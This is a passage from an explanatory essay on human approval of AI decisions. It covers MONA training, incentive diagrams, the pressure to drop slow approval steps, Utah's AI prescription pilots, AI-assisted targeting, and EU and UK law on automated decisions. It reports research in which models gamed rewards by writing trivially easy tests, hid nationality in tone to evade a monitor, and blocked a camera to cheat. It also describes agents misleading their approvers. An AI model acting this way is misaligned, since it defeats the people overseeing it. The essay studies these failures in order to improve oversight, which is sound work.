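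It is also unclear how to build such a system. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers train modern AI by rewarding behaviour, and that this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about what the user wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a broader one in which an AI learns when to act and when to ask, so whether it defers depends on what its training rewards.

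### Rewarding one step at a time

Some designs try to remove what the system would gain by manipulating the approver, without requiring it to want what people want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximize its total reward over a whole task, so it can reinforce an early step just because that step makes a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, training reinforces each step based only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

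Suppose a company trains its payment agent on the finance manager's approvals. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to send several small, tidy requests on Monday because they make the manager less careful on Friday. Under MONA, Friday's approvals don't count towards Monday's reward, so training doesn't encourage this. But the agent still gains from a misleading summary that gets a request approved the same day.

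Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough ones. (The researchers had told the model to begin as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the setting is artificial.)

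The second experiment is closer to influence as described earlier. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through tone. It presented the same thin finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and as a concern for an otherwise identical English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA didn't pass on nationality through tone, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

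In the third, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that an agent with ordinary training ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did.

MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require the overseer to recognise cheating. But the overseer must judge whether a step looks useful without seeing how it turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the loan model then made, the hidden signals about nationality came back. Withholding results from human reviewers is awkward, because feedback on results is plausibly one of the things that keeps them accurate.

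Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera experiment with one that had learned from examples, as a real overseer would have to. With the best version, the agent didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so much of the gap probably comes from too little training. An overseer who approves everything would presumably do worse, since constant approval gives the agent no guidance.

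MONA also leaves single steps unprotected. An agent that drafts 50 requests and submits the one most likely to pass, as in the previous section, needs only one step to exploit the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't cure sycophancy for this reason, and they recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Smaller steps require more approvals, though a model can give many of them during training. The method also removes only the encouragement from training, so a model that had acquired a tendency to deceive elsewhere could still deceive.

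Training an agent with MONA lowers its performance. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

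### Tracing what an agent gains from influence

Causal incentive analysis lets designers look for such problems before training. They draw a diagram of the agent's decision, its reward and everything in between, with arrows showing what affects what. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses these diagrams to distinguish what an agent has an incentive to control from what it only has an incentive to respond to. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and from there to its reward. This analysis is the counterpart of the task-by-task count for factory machines, but it shows only where a gain is possible, not how large the gain is.

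The payment agent's summary affects what the manager believes, which affects the approval and therefore the agent's reward. This gives the agent an incentive to control the manager's beliefs. The company could instead reward the agent for recommendations that match an auditor's findings, whether or not the manager approved the payment. If the auditor works from the contracts and never sees the summary, the manager's beliefs do not affect the reward. The manager can still be careless, but the agent's training no longer favours summaries that exploit that carelessness.

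Farquhar and colleagues use the same analysis to prove that, at each step, an agent with ordinary training has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while one trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the current ones. Those include the current approval, so their proof also shows that the agent still gains by misleading whoever gives it.

Changing the reward moves the pressure to another person. In the payment example, the auditor's accuracy now matters as much as the manager's did. The analysis also depends on a complete diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can fit the same probabilities equally well but imply different incentives, and that only the diagram with the true causal structure implies the correct ones. If the agent can email the auditor but the diagram omits that arrow, the diagram will wrongly show that the agent has nothing to gain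 from sending the email.

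## Speed: how the cost of the human step grows

Even if developers train an agent so that it gains nothing by misleading its approver, the organisation that uses the agent may still want to do without the approver. Approval takes time, and its share of the total time grows as machines get faster, even if the approver works at the same speed.

### A fixed step in a faster process

Suppose a 100-hour job consists of 95 hours of machine work and 5 hours of a person checking and approving. If the machines become 10 times faster, their part shrinks to 9.5 hours and the whole job takes 14.5. The job is now 6.9 times faster, and the person accounts for about a third of the time. In general, if people account for a fraction h of the original time and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/k) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl,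 who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Speed of the machines | Machine hours | Human hours | Speed of the whole job | Human share of the time | Further speed-up from dropping the human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 1 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 10 times faster | 9.5 | 5 | 6.9 times faster | 34% | 1.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.95 | 5 | 16.8 times faster | 84% | 6.3 times |
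| 1,000 times faster | 0.095 | 5 | 19.6 times faster | 98% | 54 times |

While the person takes 5 hours, the job can never run more than 20 times faster than it did originally.

At the original speed, a manager who abolished the approval step would make the job only 5% faster, too small a gain to justify a dispute with the safety department. With machines 100 times faster, abolishing the step would make the job more than six times faster. This creates pressure to remove the step even if nobody wants to evade the rule, because a manager looking for the longest delay in the process will find that it is the wait for approval.

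The manager can shorten the human step, batch it or drop it. In the third row, cutting the check from five hours to one makes the job three times faster. With batching, the person might approve 20 jobs at once from a summary, which gives whoever writes the summary more influence. The manager could also hire more approvers, which preserves human judgement, but machines that finish 100 times as many jobs need 100 times as many approvers.

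The calculation assumes that each job waits for a person to check it and that the check always takes 5 hours. But machines can start the next job while somebody checks the last one, so the wait may matter less than the number of checkers. Better tools can also speed up checking, although an agent that produces more work gives its reviewer more to read.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has planned how it will loosen a human step. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages. First, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Next, the AI issues prescriptions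 itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each week. Finally, a physician checks a sample of at least 10% each month.

The first stage of the Utah pilot covers the first 100 patients and the second covers up to 500, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician giving approval in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

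Having a physician approve every prescription is hard to sustain when subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. Suppose, for illustration, that a physician's time costs $150 an hour and each check takes three minutes. Two approvals would then cost $15, or about three months of fees. Checking only one prescription in ten would lower the average cost to 75 cents per prescription.

To leave the first stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI must also not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases it has to block or pass to a physician, such as pregnant patients. Meeting these requirements is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm in 100 patients. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions,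 the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The state asks for hundreds of cases, which would narrow this range, but 100 patients may not generate that many.

A bigger problem is that agreement depends on how carefully the physicians check. Physicians who approve everything produce 100% agreement, so the pilot would move towards less review sooner if its physicians were careless. Nolla has already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Requiring two independent physicians helps, especially if both decide on a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation.

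The limits on what the AI may prescribe justify the first loosening better than the agreement rate does. It can prescribe only approved creams and gels, and it may not treat minors or severe acne. Under the second stage's rules, a patient might use the wrong cream for about a week before a physician noticed. The harm would usually be mild and reversible, but the same delay would be unacceptable for a drug that could kill someone in a day.

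Moving to a sample requires evidence that rare errors will be found in some other way. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the five, and the physician must still recognise the error. Sampling is better at detecting a fault that affects many patients. To help catch rarer errors, the pilot also requires a physician to review every case with a side effect, and the whole service returns to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

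An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, offers some early evidence. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it can't justify the later phases, which remove that review.

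Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed 91% of the time. Agreement was 97% if approval by either of two physicians counts, but the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

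Physicians questioned the AI's decision as too quick to renew in about 6.5% of all cases and as too cautious in 8.7%. One of the company's chief executives said it can "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the AI also gets better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, that would probably make it too cautious less often and too quick to renew more often.

So far, Utah has resisted at least some of the pressure for speed. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The state also tightened the test for leaving that phase, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines, and removed two drugs from the list. In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change, so neither side can loosen the terms alone. This matters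 because the office doesn't earn money from each prescription.

### A target every 86 seconds

In war, the pressure is greater because faster decisions can save the lives of an army's own people. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026) describes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. The US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets.

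This is the average time between targets, which can be very different from the time someone had to consider each one. Planners choose many targets before a war begins, and teams work in parallel. If 100 teams had shared the work, each would have had nearly two and a half hours per target. If a careful review takes one analyst 20 minutes, 1,000 targets require about 333 hours of work, or 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a large military can supply. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that people rubber-stamped the targets.

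Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no figure. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a US Air Force officer, also describes the benefits. The admiral in charge of US forces in the region said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander credited it with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Requiring a person to approve each warning would delay it and put the crews in more danger.

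On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to US forces and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also mentions staffing cuts.

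Sources disagree about who or what was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. The Washington Institute describes Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web.

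These statements could all be true, because software can process an outdated record exactly as its makers intended, recommend a school as a target, and pass the recommendation to a person who approves it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, so it remains unclear who reviewed this target, how long they had, what they saw and what happened to the warnings. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check recent images of the site or follow up a warning.

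Overwhelmed people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. But speed makes it harder to learn from errors. If the same false assumption affects one target in 500, an army that strikes 1,000 targets over several months may discover it after the first mistake, while one that strikes them all in a day will probably make the second before anyone has examined the first. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

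### Approval and waiting in AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, so the process that produces faster machines is itself speeding up. In a March 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

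Deciding which act should need approval is difficult. A laboratory could have a person sign off on each large training run, even if AI agents had written the code, selected the data and designed the tests. The person could still refuse at that point, but would be judging months of work from a summary. If every code change needed approval instead, researchers would face the same stream of requests that leads programmers to switch off their permission prompts.

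OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives an idea of how much work still needs people. In October, the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

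If these tasks made up all of the research, and the agents finished their 46% instantly while people did the rest at the old pace, research would run only about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). This is a rough illustration, because real research also includes longer tasks and tasks that nobody hands to an agent. It suggests that people's ordinary research work still limits the pace far more than an approval step would, so adding one now would slow research relatively little. But the share of tasks completed without help doubled in seven months, and an approval step will take up a larger fraction of the total time as the rest of the work speeds up.

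A waiting rule avoids the problem of the inattentive approver, because habituation can't shorten the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. He also proposed legislation that would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

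However, a company also loses more from a fixed wait as progress speeds up. If it produces a new model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research for about 8% of that time. If it produces one every four weeks, the figure is 50%. The company can keep using its older models during the wait, so it loses only part of the work it would have done, but it loses more when each new model is a large improvement. The company therefore has the most incentive to shorten the wait when models are improving fastest, which is also when people most need time to examine them.

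### Delay as a constraint

These waiting rules suggest a defence of human approval that doesn't depend on good judgement. Even an approver who adds little insight causes delay, which constrains an optimizer by limiting how often it can try. If a reviewer catches 99% of bad requests, a program that can submit 3,000 a month is almost certain to get one through, while a program limited to one a day has a 26% chance over 30 days. Similarly, if each generation of models must wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however capable the models become.

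Delay also gives other people time to catch a problem, but this helps only if they use the time, and the time gained can be small. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

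If delay is the main benefit, a timer can provide it more cheaply and reliably than a person who clicks "approve" without reading. The argument therefore supports waiting periods more than approval requirements. It also applies only where waiting does less harm than acting wrongly. Taking two weeks to examine a powerful new model does comparatively little harm, but a 20-minute delay can be fatal to a pilot who needs a warning.

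Competition is a harder objection. In the earlier example, a company that keeps its five-hour check when machines are 100 times faster works at less than a sixth of the speed of a rival that drops it. If customers or investors prefer the rival, the check disappears from the market even though the first company never abandoned it. An army that fears a faster enemy faces similar pressure. A careful AI laboratory might also lose its lead to a less careful one without slowing the field as a whole.

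How much this matters depends on how long the delay is and who else must observe it. A laboratory several months ahead can wait 14 days and keep its lead, but one a week ahead may not be able to. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage, as in Utah, where each company needs the state's permission to loosen its review. But a strict state could still lose companies to a lenient one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. The wait that Amodei proposes for American laboratories would let developers elsewhere go faster unless their governments adopted it too. Scientists in both China and the West supported the Beijing statement, but it doesn't bind any company or government.

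## Meaningful involvement in law, and who answers for the decision

A law can bind every competitor at once, but a regulator usually reviews a decision after it has taken effect, using only a log and the company's account of its procedures. Both are mainly evidence that a person approved the decision, rather than that the person exercised judgement. Lawmakers have also tried to require judgement, with words such as "solely", "effectively" and "meaningful", and courts have had to work out what the person approving a decision must do to meet those requirements.

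### How one human step takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

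These requirements apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank whose software refuses loans needs one of the exceptions and owes applicants an explanation. If the bank has a clerk click "refuse" each time the software recommends it, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. This is avoidance in the sense used earlier, done here by adding a person.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors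 and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that the score itself can be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the score's effect on the applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is prohibited unless an exception applies. The CJEU said that a narrower reading would risk letting Article 22 be circumvented.

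The test therefore now concerns how far the lender's answer depends on the score, not just whether a person gave it. That comes close to asking whether the person's participation was nominal. But the Court did not examine what any loan officer did. It relied on the German court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes. A refusal rate near 100% can't show that loan officers don't think, because a careful officer would also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if low scores reliably predicted default. This made little difference to OQ, who needed to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score in either case.

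### What Uber's reviewers had really done

The Amsterdam courts examined the role of the human reviewers. Uber had permanently closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, ending their income from the platform. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company said that software first detected signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

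Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding, holding that the decisions were solely automated.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviews had changed anything. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, says Uber failed to show that its risk team in Kraków did much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers who sued, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

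On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. WageIndicator's summary of the case repeats the principle that a check on a decision must be more than a token act. The court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

These rulings are the best evidence that a court can tell a signal from a judgement. The burden of proof made the difference. The drivers couldn't see how the risk team worked, but Uber could have produced notes, telephone records or cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the software. A company can fake such records, but that takes more work than clicking. The financial consequences were modest, however. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000 that October,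 after Uber had failed to comply fully.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and, according to the authority, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent removals, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

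The Uber fine concerned the easier kind of case. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), from the French regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so nobody had to decide whether a reviewer had thought hard enough. A cynical company could conclude that it only needs somebody to click. However, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft guidance issued by the Dutch authority in 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it. This is a sensible response to the Uber case, but a reviewer of an accurate system will rarely have reason to overrule it. If regulators started counting reversals, companies could reverse a few decisions where doing so was harmless.

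Some systems make too many decisions for a person to review each one. In a Dutch collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to rely on an exception or change how the system works, because it could hardly have a person judge every ride.

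### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer.

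The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

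Almost everything on this list concerns what the overseer can do. A system with a clear display, a warning about automation bias, an override and a stop button could satisfy it even if the overseer accepts every output. The clause on automation bias is unusual in a statute because it addresses the possibility that the overseer will fail, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions can't prevent the bias. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph could support a stricter reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works.

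The list also describes supervision more than approval, since it doesn't require anyone to agree before the system acts. Only the fifth paragraph requires human approval before action. When a system identifies people remotely by biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

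The word "separately" is important because a second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and copies it, the rate goes back to one in ten. True independence is unlikely, because a lookalike who fools one person will often fool the next. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough, but such logs would record the confirmations without showing whether the second person looked.

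The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It also requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The overseer has no separate duty under either article, so the Act puts responsibility on organisations that can change the system or the job. "Support" might reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't limit the number of cases per hour.

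None of this is binding yet for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses the Act lists, such as employment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems that public authorities use. There is therefore no enforcement record to show how strictly Article 14 will be interpreted.

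The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters more for everyone else who works with AI.

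### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This makes explicit a test that the Amsterdam court had to infer.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what makes human involvement "meaningful". The reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count. The organisation should record how the human was involved.

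The reviewer must also meet these criteria in every case. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. In the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, a physician checks a 10% sample of prescriptions, so by this standard the other 90% are solely automated.

The regulator has already found employers failing this test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, covers companies that score job applicants automatically. Most of them believed the scores only supported a manager's decision, because a manager reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. In one case study, the tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections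 as solely automated, although a person clicked on each.

The time required explains the manager's behaviour. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are red, reading each application for five minutes takes 58 hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds takes about two. The scores are meant to save the company those hours. The case study also shows that the same person can exercise judgement for some applicants and not for others, so an average across the whole process would hide the problem from the applicants it affects.

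The British definition is stricter about token reviewers than the wording of Article 22, but less depends on it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British company may now openly automate significant decisions if it informs people, hears their side, offers human intervention and lets them contest the outcome, unless the decision uses sensitive data or relies on one particular legal basis. A British company that uses a token reviewer therefore usually avoids only these safeguards, while an EU company may be trying to avoid a prohibition.

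That gives British companies less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. A rejected applicant could also gain more from a real right of appeal than from a manager's ten-second glance. But an appeal helps only people who know about it and have the energy to use it. The regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions also isn't final. On 13 November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming.

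### What policies assume, and how often officials override

Governments impose similar requirements on themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require the human input to be meaningful. Green objects that they all assume people can do the oversight required of them, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. Such a policy may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable because an official is nominally in charge.

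Override rates give the objection some support. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

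We can't tell from these percentages how many mistakes the officials let through. If one in ten of the Polish profiles was wrong, clerks corrected at most 6% of the errors, but if one in 200 was wrong, they might have corrected nearly all of them. The higher error rate seems far more plausible for software that placed people using a short questionnaire, but nobody measured the actual rate.

Officials elsewhere have departed from the score much more often. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls about possible child neglect, and the Associated Press reported in 2022 that social workers disagreed with it about a third of the time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault gave these workers some wrong scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score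 when it was wrong, even though overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score. These findings, together with Grimon and Mills's trial, are evidence that officials do not always defer.

Green's proposal is compatible with both results. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Allegheny's workers might pass such a test, but Poland's clerks probably would not. The proposal would be expensive for a small agency. The agency would also need to repeat the test after launch, because a single test beforehand could miss habituation that develops later.

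### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when oversight fails, the wrong person often takes the blame. Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* compares a human operator with limited control over an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

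A later court case fits the pattern, though not perfectly. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. American accident investigators also blamed the operator's inattention, but criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The operator had some control and could have watched the road, but Uber controlled the conditions that made inattention likely and fatal.

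The argument for naming a liable person is that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Skitka and colleagues' experiment with accountable students, described earlier, supports this. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. People think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it.

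Officials usually know that overriding a score puts their disagreement on record, while following it lets them share the blame with the software. According to the Panoptykon report, Polish clerks left profiles unchanged partly because they feared repercussions from supervisors, lacked time and believed the software was objective. Doctors face a similar asymmetry. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged doctors in invented cases where a patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more leniently than those who rejected it. The study measured potential jurors' views, not doctors' behaviour, but a doctor who anticipates those views has a reason to agree with the AI.

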